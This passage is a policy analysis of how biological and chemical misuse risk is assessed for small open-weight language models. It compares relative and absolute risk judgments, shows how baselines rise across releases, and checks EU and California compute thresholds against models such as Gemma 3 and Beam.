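Risk also depends on how a company releases each model. A company may approve a large model partly because of safeguards on its own servers, which would not protect a smaller version released as weights. Tests of the large model's abilities still provide some evidence about the small model, but the decision that the large model was safe to offer does not apply to the small one.

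A larger model may also have passed only because other open models were equally capable. In that case, the result shows that the smaller model would add little risk, but not that the total risk is low. If the larger model fails, the smaller one may still be safe, but it needs its own test.

### Models without a published assessment

Most small models seem to have no public assessment of biological or chemical risk. Alibaba, Microsoft and Mistral do not appear to have published one for their small Qwen, Phi and Mistral models. The decision about the small Llama 3.2 models relied on tests of larger Llama models. No government institute seems to have published an assessment of a small general-purpose model either.

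Researchers have published scores for some of these models, such as the WMDP results for Qwen 2.5 and the BioLP-Bench result for QwQ-32B, but a risk assessment also has to specify a threat, a type of user, a comparison and how much help would be too much. The developers may have assessed these risks privately, but the public can't check their work.

### Can small additions mount up?

Google DeepMind expected Gemma 3 to have a "negligible effect" on overall risk because larger, powerful open models were already available. It had written almost the same sentence about Gemma 2.

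Bengio and colleagues' warning about marginal risk applies here because small increases can add up over many releases. Suppose 5% of beginners can complete a harmful task with the best available model, and developers may release any model that raises that share by no more than 2 percentage points. After ten releases, the share could reach 25% without anyone breaking the rule. A fixed limit of 15% would have prevented the sixth release.

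The baseline for measuring uplift also rises as stronger models are released. Gupta and colleagues compared several companies' safety frameworks and found that Meta's baseline includes existing AI as well as textbooks and the internet. A stronger open model from one company therefore makes it easier for the next to show that its own model adds no uplift.

Recent scores suggest how fast this can happen. In Meta's tests, the best of the three larger models scored 48.1% on questions about work with human pathogens. In Reflection AI's tests for its November 2026 report, 13 open models scored between 48.3% and 61%. Under a rule of "no worse than similar open models", the acceptable score would have risen by up to 13 points. The size of the rise is uncertain because the two companies may have used different versions of the questions.

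Measurement error can also hide small improvements. If each score has an uncertainty of 8 points, a new model could be several points better than its rivals and still look comparable. Each developer can honestly report no clear difference while the models gradually improve.

#### The role of large open models

Large open models probably do most to raise the baseline, because anyone able to run one has little to gain from a weaker model. Özcan and colleagues observe that open-weight models catch up with closed ones within a few months. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated from general benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December 2026.

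A small model mainly lets more people run a model privately. At 4 bits per parameter, Code World Model takes up 16 gigabytes and Qwen3-Coder takes up 240. Someone with a single graphics card can run the first but would have to rent or buy much more hardware to run the second. For that person, the right comparison is with other models that fit on the same card.

Meta did not publish that comparison for biology or chemistry. It did report that Code World Model outperformed open models of similar size on programming tests, so the model probably offered people with modest hardware something new in programming, but it is unknown whether it offered them anything new in biology.

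Access may still make little difference to overall risk, because few attackers may specifically need a small model. Comparing test scores can't show how many do.

### The case for judging absolute risk

A finding that a new model is no riskier than existing models shows that it is safe only if those models are known to be safe. Meta compared Code World Model with Qwen3-Coder, and Reflection AI compared Beam with Kimi K3 and 11 other open models. Future developers can add Beam to their own comparisons.

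All 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison scored well above the 31% expert reference on questions about human pathogens, and Beam, which scored highest, nearly doubled it. Beam's "Limited" rating is compatible with these scores because it concerns differences between models, so it does not show whether the level they share is dangerous.

An absolute assessment uses a fixed limit, such as OpenAI's "High" threshold. Because that limit stays the same when competitors release better models, assessors can tell when the whole field has crossed it. Governments can then strengthen defences such as controls on materials, even if blocking one more release would achieve little.

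Fixed thresholds are much harder to apply because nobody knows what score on a troubleshooting test corresponds to meaningful help in a laboratory, and the trials that could show this are expensive. A strict threshold could also block the release of a useful small model while a more dangerous large one stays online. Withholding the small model would then do almost nothing to reduce risk, and its lawful users would have to go without it.

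Relative comparisons are therefore a reasonable guide to whether one small release changes anything, but a poor guide to how worried people should be about open models as a whole. Developers can use the same tests to compare a model with both other models and human experts, as Meta did for Code World Model. It scored below the larger open models and about level with human experts in written troubleshooting. Meta based its conclusion on the comparison with other models, although the comparison with experts is better evidence of how much the model could help a beginner.

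### Which models the rules cover

Laws and company policies often determine whether anyone has to assess a small model. The main legal measure is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such a model must evaluate it and reduce those risks, even if they release the weights. Developers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as documentation, and the Act waives some of these for open models. The Act suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and broad training counts as general-purpose, but size alone does not trigger a risk assessment.

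California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties, which include publishing a safety framework and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The table compares estimates for several models with these thresholds. They use the token counts that the developers published.

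| Model | Training tokens | Share of EU threshold | Share of California threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 trillion | 1% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 trillion | 9% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14 trillion | 23% | 2.3% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 19 trillion | 9% | 0.9% |
| Beam, initial training only | 23.8 trillion | 33% | 3.3% |

A 35-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for each token would need about 48 trillion training tokens to reach the EU threshold, more than three times as many as Gemma 3 27B was trained on. It would need about 480 trillion to reach California's threshold. Small models therefore usually fall outside both jurisdictions' risk-assessment duties. Even Beam's initial training falls below the EU threshold, although the four weeks of large-scale reinforcement learning that followed might have taken the total past it.

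These estimates also leave out some of the computation behind a small model. Google DeepMind trained every Gemma 3 model by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the predictions of a larger "teacher" model. The figures in the table include only the small model's own training, not the computation that went into its teacher. Two models with the same figure can therefore differ in ability because one had a better teacher.

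The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training used less computation than the EU's threshold, based on factors such as the model's abilities, size and number of users. This would allow regulators to deal with an unusually capable small model, but someone would first have to notice its capabilities.

In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a specialised model can matter at a smaller scale. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no federal law seems to have replaced either threshold.

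#### Company policies

Companies can assess models even when no law requires it, as Meta did with Code World Model, but their policies tend to focus on the most capable systems. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* states that its processes apply specifically to frontier AI, and Google DeepMind's rule of thumb leads to lighter testing of less capable models.

A policy that covers only models near the frontier can miss a small model that improves every year, because the frontier advances too. Under a fixed compute threshold, better training methods let developers build more capable models without reaching the threshold. Small models can therefore escape assessment under either policy, even if they become good enough to help a beginner cause harm.

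Özcan and colleagues recommend a tiered system that bases release decisions on demonstrated safety and the context of use rather than precedent. For small models, a developer could start with written tests that take little effort to run, and do more work only if the scores came close to those of human experts. Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters and no special training in biology, would already have required that further work.
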